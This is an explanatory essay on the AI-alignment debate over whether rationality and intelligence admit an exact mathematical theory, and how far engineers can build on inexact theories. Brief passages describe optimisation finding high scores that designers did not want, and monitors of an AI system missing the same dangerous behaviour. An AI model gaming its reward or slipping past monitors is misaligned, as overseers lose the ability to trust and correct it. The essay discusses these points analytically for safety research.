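- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to people. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal Bayesian reasoners with the same prior cannot give an event different probabilities once each one's probability is common knowledge between them.
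- Some moral reasoning is simply correct, as in mathematics, and it makes sense to define what people really value as what they would value after an idealised process of reflection.
- Contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad even when they do no obvious harm.

Ngo didn't claim that all of these were false. He thought mathematics had a good record of describing the world, but was less likely to succeed with intelligent thought than that record would suggest. His main reason was that every known example of intelligence is messy. People mostly reason by linking vague concepts and recognising patterns, which nobody knows how to formalise. Neural networks, the closest artificial equivalent, are messy too.

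He considered the objection that people are good at many things evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that something general underlies intelligence, however messy it looks. He answered that animals can also be fit in environments that are new to them. Rabbits did very well in Australia, but that doesn't make fitness any easier to describe exactly. This is a fair answer, but it gives no further reason to think intelligence is messy.

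After a long discussion, Ngo said his doubts were mainly about the limiting case, "perfect intelligence". One person can be more intelligent than another even if that phrase means nothing, just as one fox can be fitter than another although no fox could be perfectly fit. Physicists have learned a lot from extreme cases, as Einstein did in his thought experiments about very high speeds. But Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by analysing animals that live forever and have unlimited offspring. He thought theorists were more likely to understand intelligence by studying how existing minds work.

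### Fitness has equations too

Several people replied that biologists do have exact mathematics about fitness. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, mentioned the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Suppose each parent has a trait with value z and leaves w offspring, and let z̄ and w̄ be the averages over all parents. The average value of the trait changes from one generation to the next by

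Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which equals the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its offspring, and E means the average over all parents.

In a population of 100 moths that reproduce once and die, 40 are dark (z = 1) and leave 3 offspring each, and 60 are light (z = 0) and leave 2 each. The average number of offspring is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. The covariance is 0.4 × 3 − 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.24. If all the offspring have their parent's colour, the second term is zero and the share of dark moths rises by 0.24/2.4 = 0.1, from 40% to 50%. A head count gives the same answer, because 120 of the 240 offspring are dark. If one in ten of the dark moths' offspring turns out light, Δz is −0.1 for dark parents, the second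 term is 0.4 × 3 × (−0.1)/2.4 = −0.05, and the share rises only to 45%.

The equation holds for every population because it follows by algebra from the definitions. For the same reason, a biologist can't use it to work out why dark moths leave three offspring. She has to count the offspring, and count again if soot washes off the trees and birds start to spot dark moths more easily. Filan described the theory as mathematical, with some inputs that are hard to specify.

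Ngo could accept all this, since he had only denied that anyone can calculate fitness from more basic traits. He pointed out that people can also define intelligence without a model of how it works, as Legg and Hutter did when they defined it as expected performance on a broad range of tasks. But the example weakens his contrast between fitness and momentum, because a quantity without a simple formula can still belong to an exact theory. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, noted that even momentum has no clear definition in some curved spacetimes, and physicists use it anyway.

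### A theory of planets and a map of Africa

Kosoy gave the fullest defence of an exact theory. She argued that a general theory should be simpler than a description of any one thing it covers. A theory of planets is simpler than a complete description of the Earth, and nobody expects it to include an equation for the coastline of Africa. Human brains are complicated because they are adapted to particular bodies and environments and full of evolutionary accidents. A theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds, so it could ignore those details.

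She described science as a tower, with mathematics and fundamental physics at the bottom and fields such as biology and economics further up. Scientists use mathematical models on every floor, but the models on higher floors are less accurate or contain more numbers that they have to measure. In the tower for intelligence, the lowest floor would hold very general results, including some about limited computation. For example, whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, is the same for all ordinary computer designs. Whether the power is two or three can depend on the design, so that question belongs on a higher, messier floor.

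This is a good answer to the argument that human intelligence is messy and therefore has no simple theory, but it leaves open how much a simple theory would explain. From the strength of rock and the pull of gravity, a geologist can estimate that mountains on Earth can't be much taller than about ten kilometres and that mountains on Mars can be taller, but she can't work out where the mountains are. An engineer would want to know whether a simple theory could predict the dangers of advanced AI, as it does the height limit, or whether those dangers depend on details the theory leaves out, as the locations of mountains do.

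Kosoy thought they were like the height limit. In her view, AI risk comes from the very general fact about optimisation that a system pushing hard to raise a score will tend to find cases where the score is high but the result is not what its designers wanted. She did not think the risk came from details of hardware or of the particular world people live in. Ngo expected a general theory to produce only statements such as "agents with more computing power do better in new environments", which are true but not much use for safety. Neither could settle the disagreement without having the theory.

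Kosoy also argued that rationality is even more fundamental than physics, because people use it to find the laws of physics, and so it should have a simple theory. This argument is weaker, because a tool for finding simple laws doesn't have to be simple itself. Ngo replied that people can use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, even though mathematics is much more complicated.

Another commenter defended the search for simple laws with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group assumes that planets move in circles and tries to measure the circles, while the other assumes that nature is too complicated for such a rule. The first group is wrong about the circles, but its successors will be the ones who eventually find the right laws, because the second group has nothing to work on. Ngo answered that the story depends on the choice of planets as the example. Experiments can help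 someone learn what makes people happy or new companies succeed, while a theorist with elegant equations may get nowhere. He saw the habit of choosing examples from physics as a symptom of the view he was criticising.

### Do better algorithms get messier?

One commenter shared Kosoy's view until Ngo's essay changed his mind. He explained why with the example of matrix multiplication, writing that even for a simple mathematical problem, algorithms don't get simpler as they get better.

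The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) takes n multiplications for each of the n² numbers in the answer, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works on larger matrices if each is split into four blocks and the blocks are multiplied the same way. Doubling n then multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight, so it grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. For n = 1,024, this reduces it from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. But Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions at each step, where the usual method needs 4, and its formulas are hard to guess from the definition of matrix multiplication.

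ω is the lowest exponent that any matrix multiplication algorithm can reach or come arbitrarily close to. For decades, theorists' upper bounds on ω fell slowly as their methods became more intricate. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues reported lowering the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They reformulated a large numerical optimisation problem, designed a new algorithm for it using machine learning techniques, and refined that algorithm with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs. This history seemed to fit the commenter's rule well.

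Kosoy had answered him in 2018 with two possibilities. Matrix multiplication might have a best exponent, and people might be able to find and understand both an algorithm that reaches it and a proof that nothing does better. Or there might be an endless series of better and more complicated algorithms, in which case finding the next one might be practically impossible, and people could hope to prove that. Either way, she thought, people would understand how hard matrix multiplication is, and she expected intelligence to be understandable in the same sense. If intelligence turned out to be like the endless series, she thought advanced AI would probably take much longer to arrive, because evolution had used enormous resources on a search that people couldn't easily match.

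In early October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that ω is at most 2.25. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof is 13 pages long and non-constructive, meaning it shows that fast algorithms exist without producing one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon supplied an explicit algorithm, which applies one fixed identity repeatedly and uses only whole-number arithmetic. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gave another version of the proof, which works in every number system where division is possible. The new bound is far better than the previous record, and its proof is shorter and cleaner, which counts against the rule that better results always need messier arguments.

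On 24 November OpenAI released a second preprint, which claims that ω is exactly 9/4. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the proof is 111 pages long and relies on other new manuscripts. OpenAI said it had verified a version of the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. That version doesn't allow division, but this makes little difference to the exponent. By the end of the month, Maier knew of no one who had run the check independently. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was willing to assume that such proofs are correct until someone shows otherwise. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026) explicitly assumes the lower bound. In December, Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*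 reported that specialists had not yet confirmed the work.

If the proof is right, matrix multiplication is close to Kosoy's first possibility, though a 111-page proof may not meet her condition that people can understand it. The result would also be a warning about arguments from elegance. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, but the proof would show that it has a different, though still simple, value. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology said in a 2021 Quanta Magazine article that he wanted ω to be 2 "because it's beautiful", and admitted that scientific thinking was hard to tell from wishful thinking.

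The comparison with intelligence has limits. Everyone agreed beforehand to judge multiplication algorithms by how few operations they need, but intelligence has no such agreed measure. Leike and Hutter showed that how agents rank on Legg and Hutter's measure can depend entirely on the choice of universal Turing machine. The exponent also describes only how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, and Maier doesn't expect the result to change practical computing.

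The commenter's second argument, which the new proofs don't affect, was that machine learning can produce a program that performs well but is very long and hard to prove anything about, and that human intelligence may be the same. Kosoy replied that theorists can sometimes prove that a learning method will generalise well, even if nobody understands what it has learned. She attributed the lack of good theory for deep learning to the field's youth, and noted that people built engines before they had thermodynamics. The commenter still thought it might be impossible to prove much about some complicated things.

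### Messy reasoners and confused researchers

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, also thinks good reasoning is messy in its details, according to Jessica Taylor, who worked with MIRI. She described his long disagreement with MIRI's researchers as a choice between two research programmes. Christiano wanted to learn how to align messy systems, such as those engineers find by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small corrections, while MIRI wanted to develop principled systems based on theories similar to Bayesian probability. Christiano has also argued that conscious deliberation is not fundamental to the human mind, because reflexes drive behaviour and deliberation both results from them and feeds into them.

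Good reasoning could be messy in detail and still have an exact theory. Deep Blue combined an exact search with a messy scoring function, and a program could likewise approximate a simple ideal of reasoning with millions of learned habits. Christiano's view matters more directly for safety work, because if the systems that companies build are messy, researchers need methods that work on them, even if someone discovers what ideal reasoning is.

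Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, rejected the realist view that there is a true rationality, a true decision theory or even a true notion of intelligence out in the world. He worked on these subjects anyway because he was confused about them, and he thought safety work was fairly hopeless while researchers remained so confused about what agents are and how they reason.

Demski also used Ngo's analogy to argue for theory. He thought intelligence probably is more like fitness than momentum, but he pointed out that evolutionary biologists still consider fitness very important. A biologist who had never heard of evolution should want to explain why a bat's wing, a whale's flipper and a human hand contain similar bones, even if the explanation never produces a formula for fitness. Demski thought people might one day understand agents well enough to build one entirely from parts they understand,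 but he didn't expect them to predict exactly what a system would learn from a complicated task.

Ngo said this made MIRI's position clearer to him, but he thought its researchers were mostly studying the limiting case. Demski replied that they had inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to take it apart. His example was logical induction, which describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can improve. Ngo still doubted that theorists should start with perfect rationality and then make it more realistic. If the ideal makes no sense, he argued, a more modest version of it probably won't either. Demski answered that Bayesian decision theory was already a fairly useful starting point, since people can handle many gambles by estimating probabilities and comparing expected values, and statisticians use probability theory as a precise tool.

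Ngo could be right about intelligence without undermining Demski's case for research. That case depends on Demski's judgement that current approaches will fail without better understanding, which Christiano and Dewey did not share.

Some of the disagreement was over what "realism" meant. Filan later thought that he, Demski and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had been arguing partly about different things. Shah had taken the opposite of realism to mean that a theory of rationality could be only about as exact as the political theory of liberalism, while Demski had population genetics in mind. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, distinguishes Ngo's doubts about whether a mathematical theory exists from Shah's doubts about whether it would help anyone align an AI system. Shah had restated the question as one about how many layers people can build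 on a theory.

### What a competent agent has to know

Theorists can prove exact facts about parts of intelligence without having a theory of the whole. For example, *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, which gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state.

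The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the results of an action depend only on the current state. The agent receives a goal and follows a fixed rule for acting on it. It can make mistakes, but for every goal in a large set, its chance of success must be at least some fixed fraction, such as 90%, of the best possible chance. The set includes goals that take many steps.

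The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between goals. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens on 70% of attempts, and an observer doesn't know this figure. She tells the robot to push 100 times and lets it choose between two targets: the door must open at most k times, or more than k times. The robot's first move shows which target it has chosen. If k is 50, a competent robot will choose "more than 50", and if k is 90, it will choose "at most 90". It switches when k is about 70, so the observer can infer from its choices alone that the door opens about 70% of the time.

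An imperfect robot may choose wrongly when the two targets are about equally likely to be met. The number of openings in 100 pushes typically varies by about 4.6 either way, so her estimate could be off by several percentage points. In 10,000 pushes, the number typically varies by about 46, which is less than half a percentage point. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agent can handle. An agent that is good only at one-step goals needn't contain such a model.

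The theorem shows that an observer can extract a world model from the agent's choices, though this may take a great many questions. It doesn't imply that the agent uses the model to plan, or that an engineer could find it in one place inside a neural network. It also doesn't imply that the agent has goals of its own, since in the proof somebody else supplies them. Researchers also use "world model" more loosely, for video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Real agents rarely see the whole state of their world, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation, and to agents that can achieve fewer goals than the original theorem required.

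This is good evidence for part of what Kosoy believed, because the theorem covers every agent that meets its conditions, however messy the agent is inside. But it is also consistent with Ngo's view. An agent that is good at many goals in a complicated world must contain a lot of complicated information, and the theorem doesn't supply that information, just as the Price equation doesn't supply the number of moths. The theorem is an exact result about what competence requires, but it doesn't explain how an agent gets its knowledge or decides what to do with it.

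### Do coherence theorems constrain real agents?

People have argued for longer about coherence theorems, a group of results on how agents choose. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to exchange any drink for one she prefers. Starting with tea, she pays to swap it for juice, then the juice for coffee, then the coffee for tea. She ends up with the drink she started with and three pence less, and a trader can repeat this cycle, which economists call a money pump, until she runs out of money.

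In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if it assigns each outcome a number, called a utility, and maximises expected utility. One condition, transitivity, rules out circles like the one above. Another, completeness, requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Yudkowsky has used results of this kind to argue that sufficiently capable AI systems will look to people like maximisers of expected utility, because any other behaviour would forgo gains that a capable system could collect.

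Shah objected in 2018 that this conclusion excludes no behaviour unless someone limits what the utilities can depend on. If they can depend on everything that happens, the woman with the drinks may value swapping, in which case she has lost nothing. A robot that twitches forever maximises a utility function that gives 1 to a lifetime of twitching and 0 to everything else. The theorem is informative only with an extra assumption, such as that the agent cares about money or about the final state of the world, and that assumption has to come from the theorist's knowledge of the agent.

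The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that agents can also avoid losses without complete preferences. Someone choosing between jobs in Paris and Rome might be unable to rank the two, even if Paris comes with a £100 bonus. She isn't indifferent, because then the bonus would decide it. If she accepts Paris with the bonus, swaps it for Rome, and then swaps Rome for Paris without the bonus, she has lost £100. She can prevent this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already given up, which means refusing the last swap. No trader can exploit her if she follows this rule, even though no single utility function describes her preferences.

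John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that year that an agent like this often has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. If it could commit in advance to a way of settling such choices, it could sometimes do better by all of its own standards, so over time it might come to behave like a utility maximiser. This depends on the agent noticing the opportunity and being able to commit.

Everyone in this dispute accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but they disagree about whether real agents meet its conditions or will come to meet them. Ngo distrusted the idea that contradictions are a problem even when they do no harm, and he thought a much smarter agent might still be made of loosely connected parts, as people are. Training can remove an inconsistency that lowers a system's reward during training, but it doesn't directly select against one that never does, and nobody has a general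 way to predict which inconsistencies will remain.

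## How precise must a theory be before others can build on it?

In 2020 Rohin Shah tried a new explanation of his disagreement with Demski, based on how people build complicated things rather than on how "real" rationality is. This turned Ngo's question about exact theories into a practical one about how much engineers can build on top of a theory that is only roughly right.

People who build something complicated together usually divide it into layers. Each layer is an abstraction, a description that lets its users ignore most of what lies beneath. Shah's example was addition. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume she will get the sum. The processor handles numbers in pieces of fixed size, and a large sum may not fit in one, but the people who wrote Python took care of that. In C, an older language, she has to think about it herself. A whole number in C usually occupies 32 bits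 and can be no larger than 2,147,483,647. If she adds 1 to that, she may well get −2,147,483,648. C still lets her ignore how the circuits add two bits.

Programmers call an abstraction leaky if its users sometimes have to deal with the details it should hide. Rice and Manheim quote the programmer Joel Spolsky's claim that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. Even Python's addition leaks, giving 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004 because the computer stores these fractions in binary and has to round them.

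Shah thought leaks in an abstraction were especially harmful to groups. People communicate much more slowly than they think, so those who understand one layer can't pass on every caveat to those working on the layers above. He concluded that people can build on an abstraction only if its predictions are extremely accurate. Logic gates, the small circuits that compute "and", "or" and "not", meet this standard. Engineers built processors from them, then operating systems, programming languages and search engines, and nobody could explain how a search engine works in terms of gates alone.

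An inexact theory is useful for conclusions that stay close to the theory. For example, overusing antibiotics makes them less effective because the bacteria that survive are the ones that resist the drug. This conclusion from the theory of evolution is valuable, but the whole explanation fits in a sentence and uses the theory's own terms. Shah expected a theory of rationality to be useful in the same limited way. He thought MIRI's theories would always be relatively imprecise and that real advanced AI systems would be at least two levels above them, so such a theory might let people say some interesting things about AI, but not very much. He held these views with weak confidence.

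He compared MIRI's researchers to biologists who study what makes animals fit. That question is fascinating, but someone who wants to know how antidepressants work would do better to give one to an animal and see what happens. He was more hopeful about inexact work that is directly about advanced AI. In the comments under *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, he gave the example of people who say that anyone could just unplug a dangerous AI. He thought it was important and great that researchers had cleared up this confusion, which they had done without needing an exact theory.

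### Three kinds of level

Shah's chain ran from MIRI's theory to machine learning to advanced AI. He admitted that these are not exactly layers of abstraction, but thought the same principle applied. Whether it applies depends on the kind of levels in the chain.

Daniel Filan, in his replies to Shah, distinguished levels of abstraction from levels of implementation. In his example, a theorist uses logical induction, MIRI's theory of uncertainty about mathematics, to define a decision theory, and then uses the decision theory to work out how several agents that follow it would behave together. Those are two levels of abstraction above logical induction. To run any of this on a computer, an engineer would also need a learning algorithm, a library for arithmetic on rounded numbers, and chips, which are levels of implementation below the theory. Filan thought most of these were unproblematic,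 apart from machine learning, which has too little theory of its own.

Shah's account of MIRI's plan fits neither description. In it, theorists develop a theory, AI researchers use it to change how they do machine learning, and the new methods lead to safe AI. Issa Rice called such steps levels of indirection. A search engine runs on logic gates, so it would stop working if they did. An advanced AI made by machine learning would not run on MIRI's theory. If the theory turned out to be wrong, the system would work exactly as before, but its designers would have had bad advice.

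Rice and Manheim describe this kind of chain in terms of assumptions, since a plan that needs many things to be true is weaker than one that needs few. Suppose a plan works only if the theory is right about reasoners in general, someone turns it into advice about training, developers follow the advice, and the advice holds for larger systems. If each of these is 70% likely given the ones before it, the plan has about a 24% chance of working. This is a good reason to doubt the plan, but it has little to do with leaks. Making the theory more exact would help with only some of the assumptions, since developers might ignore an exact theory and adopt a rough idea they can see how to use.

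Shah was more optimistic about Vanessa Kosoy's research because her plans are directly about the AI system that people would eventually build. Kosoy replied that several of MIRI's topics also matter to her work. For instance, she thought an AI would need an account of "what would happen if" to translate its user's knowledge into its own terms. If she is right, MIRI's theory could inform hers, which could then inform the design of real systems.

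If people built an advanced AI directly from MIRI's theory, without machine learning, the indirection would mostly disappear. Shah said he would then ask when the theory would account for limited computing power.

### What "precise" means

Rice turned Shah's argument into a definition. A precise theory can support two or more levels of abstraction or indirection, and an imprecise one can support at most one. With this definition, it is true by definition that an imprecise theory can't support a system two levels above it. Nobody can learn anything about rationality or AI from that statement alone. Someone who wants to use the argument against MIRI still has to show that

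- theories that are inexact in the ordinary sense, meaning that they make only rough predictions, cannot support two levels;
- any theory of rationality will be inexact in that sense;
- advanced AI is at least two levels above the theory, counting in a way that makes the number matter.

People who disagree about Ngo's question will disagree about the second of these. The third is difficult because there is no standard way to count layers. One textbook might describe five layers between logic gates and a search engine, and another fifteen.

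Rice and Manheim also explain the distinction more loosely, likening precise theories to pure mathematics and physics, and imprecise ones to analogies that are useful locally. Their borderline case is economics. In the mid-twentieth century, economists began trying to derive the behaviour of whole economies from individual choices, starting with a person's preferences, then explaining trade and markets, then the balance of supply and demand across all markets, and finally inflation and recessions. To the extent that this succeeded, Rice and Manheim would call the theory precise. By this standard, a theory could be precise even though people's preferences are hard to measure and they often choose badly, so many layers of theory could rest on a base that doesn't make exact predictions.

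### Building on theories that are only roughly right

Filan thought people already build on theories much less exact than physics, such as those of business management and political liberalism. Management theories are rough, but advice based on them can make companies more productive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this in India by giving free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants, and productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. For liberalism, Filan pointed to the United States, whose founders argued at length about how to use a state to protect individual liberty and then designed a government on that basis.

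Shah accepted that these theories were worth developing, but said people had built only one level above them. Filan was confused about why this did not count as building on a theory. There was also arguably more than one level. The American founders reasoned from ideas about power and liberty to a constitution. Legislatures and courts have built more than two centuries of law on that constitution, and companies write contracts that rely on that law.

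However, people have repaired that structure constantly. When a law fails, someone notices and a court or legislature changes it. Filan acknowledged that the theories behind his examples drew on a lot of experimentation, that the American government is not highly reliable at preserving liberty, and that few individual businesses are highly reliable. He didn't think anything built on such theories would meet strict security standards. His examples are good evidence that people can build something useful on an inexact theory if they can fix it as they go.

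Demski's example is the theory of kin selection, which uses fitness to explain why animals help their relatives. A gene for helping tends to spread if r × b > c, where r measures how closely the two animals are related, b is the number of offspring the relative gains, and c is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have r = 1/2, so a bird that gives up one chick so that its full sister can raise three more meets this condition, since 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. Biologists have built further theories on this rule, although nobody can calculate fitness from an animal's other traits.

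Shah admitted that he had been ignoring cases like this. He would also accept a theory containing a complicated quantity, such as fitness, if people could estimate it well in practice.

Demski doubted that a theory's exactness was a good guide to its usefulness. Astronomy is very exact but has few industrial applications, while medicine has many despite being messy. He thought evolutionary theory had few everyday uses mainly because evolution is slow, and that it would matter a great deal to anyone sending life to other planets to develop over geological time. So he wanted to ask whether a theory of rationality is the kind that applies to building intelligent machines.

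Shah conceded that an inexact theory can still help when people need to get everything right the first time. His example was antibiotics. He expected that doctors who knew nothing about evolution would eventually have learned not to overuse them, but later and after more deaths. If AI makes a sudden jump in ability, developers will have less chance to learn from experiments beforehand. Shah agreed that his preferred approach would then look worse, but he still wasn't convinced that MIRI's would be the right one.

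### Backup copies

Filan agreed with Shah that each layer adds requirements, any of which can fail. If a system has a hundred independent requirements and each has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%.

But designers can make one layer tolerate faults in the layer below. Filan pointed out that some of the transistors in his computer can fail without stopping it from working, because the layers above allow for a certain number of failures. Suppose the designer of the system with a hundred requirements uses three components for each one and goes by the majority. A requirement now fails only if at least two of its three components fail, which has a probability of

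3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

All hundred requirements then hold with a probability of about 97%, as long as the components fail independently and the voting always works.

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures come from something that disables all three components at once, such as a power cut. Each requirement then fails about 0.12% of the time, and the whole system has about an 88% chance of working. Adding more copies can't raise this above about 90%, because shared failures alone make each requirement fail 0.1% of the time. If every failure is shared by all three components, the 200 spare components don't help and the system's chance of working drops back to 37%.

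Independence is hard to achieve because people who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. In a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Filan applied the same idea to markets, which economists may be able to model well even if individuals often make mistakes, provided the mistakes are uncorrelated. If 10,000 buyers each misjudge the value of something by about £10 in random directions, their average judgement will typically be off by about 10p. But if they all overvalue it by £5 because they have read the same misleading review, the average will be off by £5 however many buyers there are.

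Redundancy works better against scattered faults in components than against a mistake in the theory behind the design. If engineers use three programs to monitor an AI system but design all three from the same wrong account of how it reasons, the programs will tend to miss the same dangerous behaviour. Filan concluded that the more levels people have to build, the harder it is to make each one tolerate the failures below it, and the more they should want the lowest levels to be exact.

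### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

How each layer changes the errors it receives matters more than the number of layers. Suppose every layer introduces a 1% error and multiplies the error from the layer below by some factor.

- If the factor is 2, the total error after each of the first five layers is 1%, 3%, 7%, 15% and 31%.
- If the factor is 1, the errors simply add up, and the total is 5% after five layers and 100% after a hundred.
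- If the factor is 1/2, the total goes from 1% to 1.5% to 1.75% and never goes above 2%, even after a thousand layers.

Logic gates belong to the last group. In a family of chips used since the 1960s, a gate treats any input below 0.8 volts as a zero but outputs a zero at 0.4 volts or less. The next gate therefore removes any electrical noise of less than 0.4 volts, so engineers can connect millions of gates in sequence without the noise building up.

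The transistors inside the gates vary, but engineers don't need an exact theory of each one because they designed the gates so that a simple, exact description would be true of them. Shah's best example of a precise theory is therefore partly an example of good design. This helps the case for MIRI's work if people can design an AI system to match a theory. It helps much less if they have to apply the theory to a trained network, because nobody designed the network so that errors in the theory would shrink.

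Some layers increase errors, and an important one is the search for the best option. Suppose a thousand designs are equally good, and an engineer's score for each is wrong by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores are right on average, but the design with the highest score is overrated by about 3.2 points on average. With a million designs, it would be overrated by nearly 5. Training a neural network is also a search for high scores, which is why Kosoy worried about systems that strongly optimize a score. If a theory is slightly wrong about what designers should reward, training may make the error much larger.

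### Knowing how wrong a theory is

In a comment, David Manheim disagreed with Rice's definition of a precise theory as one that people can move many levels away from without losing precision. If a theory describes a system exactly at one level, any abstraction from it will predict less well, leaving aside how much computation each requires. Manheim thought people can move between levels in physics because they know how much precision they lose by doing so. He and Rice kept the definition in the paper they later wrote together.

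Engineers can build on Newton's mechanics even though it is inexact, because they know when they can rely on it. Physicists can calculate its errors using relativity. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, Newton's formula for momentum is off by about five parts in a quadrillion, which a car designer can ignore. But clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day compared with clocks on the ground, because of the satellites' speed and the weaker gravity at their height. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so engineers have to correct for it.

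Manheim argued that economists lack this kind of knowledge about psychology. In his view, their problem is their inability to work out how errors in their models of people affect a whole economy, not the errors themselves. He thought they were often better off assuming that people are perfectly rational, which they know is false, because they can at least begin to estimate how far wrong that assumption is. A more realistic model is harder to use if nobody can tell what effects its remaining errors will have.

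This is a better standard than the number of levels. It explains why people can build on Newton's theory even though it is false, and it gives theorists the definite task of finding limits on the error. It also makes things harder for MIRI in one way, because an engineer using a simplified theory of reasoning would need to know how much worse its predictions become for a real system, and the theory of AIXI provides no such figure for the robot in the scrapyard.

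### A few likely assumptions

Demski thought Shah was asking for the wrong kind of confidence. A computer security expert tries to show that a system is secure using only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict everything that will happen. She usually doesn't need an exact model of the attackers, and a system that depends on one is less likely to be secure. Five independent assumptions that are each 99% likely have about a 95% chance of all being true, compared with about 37% for a hundred.

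The one-time pad shows that a cipher can be proved secure against any eavesdropper without a theory of attackers. The sender combines each letter of a message with a letter from a random key. If the key is as long as the message, stays secret and is never reused, every possible message of that length is equally consistent with what an eavesdropper sees. Claude Shannon proved that no attacker can do better than guess, however clever she is and however much computing power she has.

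Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people build. If that system is one or more levels above an inexact theory, he thought it would be hard even to state the right assumptions and nearly impossible to be very confident in them. The history of the one-time pad supports him. During the Second World War the Soviet Union printed some pages of its pads twice, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic. The theorem that the pad is secure was exact and remained true, but its assumption that no page is reused was false in practice. The Soviets could have stated that assumption in a few words and checked it at the printing works. Nobody can yet give a comparably short list of assumptions for a large neural network, and checking that a real machine satisfies them is a separate problem.

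### Are there useful error bounds for deep learning?

Filan suggested that people could build safely on a mathematical theory that came with "error bars". Shah said he would be surprised if a theory of embedded rationality had error bounds narrow enough to be useful. In deep learning, for example, as far as he knew, theories of how trained networks handle new data gave useful bounds only in special cases, which did not include the field's main successes.

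Such theories produce generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data, and it holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. The simplest case is a model that an engineer chooses before seeing any data. If she tests it on m examples, then with probability 1 − δ its true error rate is higher than the measured one by at most

√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

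With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.2 percentage points.

A training program chooses a model after seeing the data, and with enough candidates some will fit the data by luck. To allow for this, theorists divide δ among all the candidates beforehand, in proportion to a prior P(h) for each candidate h. The bound becomes

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

A candidate with a low prior gets a small share of δ and so a wide margin. Many recent bounds use Solomonoff's prior, and take the size of a model's compressed file as an upper limit on the length of its shortest description. With 10,000 examples, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a margin of about 19 percentage points. At a million bits, the margin is about 590 points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, meaning true but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

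*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous bounds of modern networks largely to their very large number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them. But a bound can also be vacuous when an engineer changes no parameters and only looks for a good prompt, the text that instructs the model. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Specifying a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits. With only 100 examples, the margin is then about 105 percentage points.

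The first bounds for language models that beat random guessing treated each document as one example. They applied only to versions of GPT-2, an early model, that were so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted every token as an example, using mathematics that allows each token to depend on earlier ones. They obtained bounds that beat random guessing for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people were using in practice. At 2 bits per parameter, the model takes up 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens of data, the square root in the formula is about 0.2, so the true loss could exceed the measured loss by up to about a fifth of the loss's possible range.

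This guarantee covers only contexts that occur in the data, and limits the average loss on a newly drawn next token after each of them. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative because many different tokens could follow most contexts. They estimated, for several sizes of GPT-2, the quantity that their method bounds, and found that it was closely correlated with the models' accuracy on other tasks.

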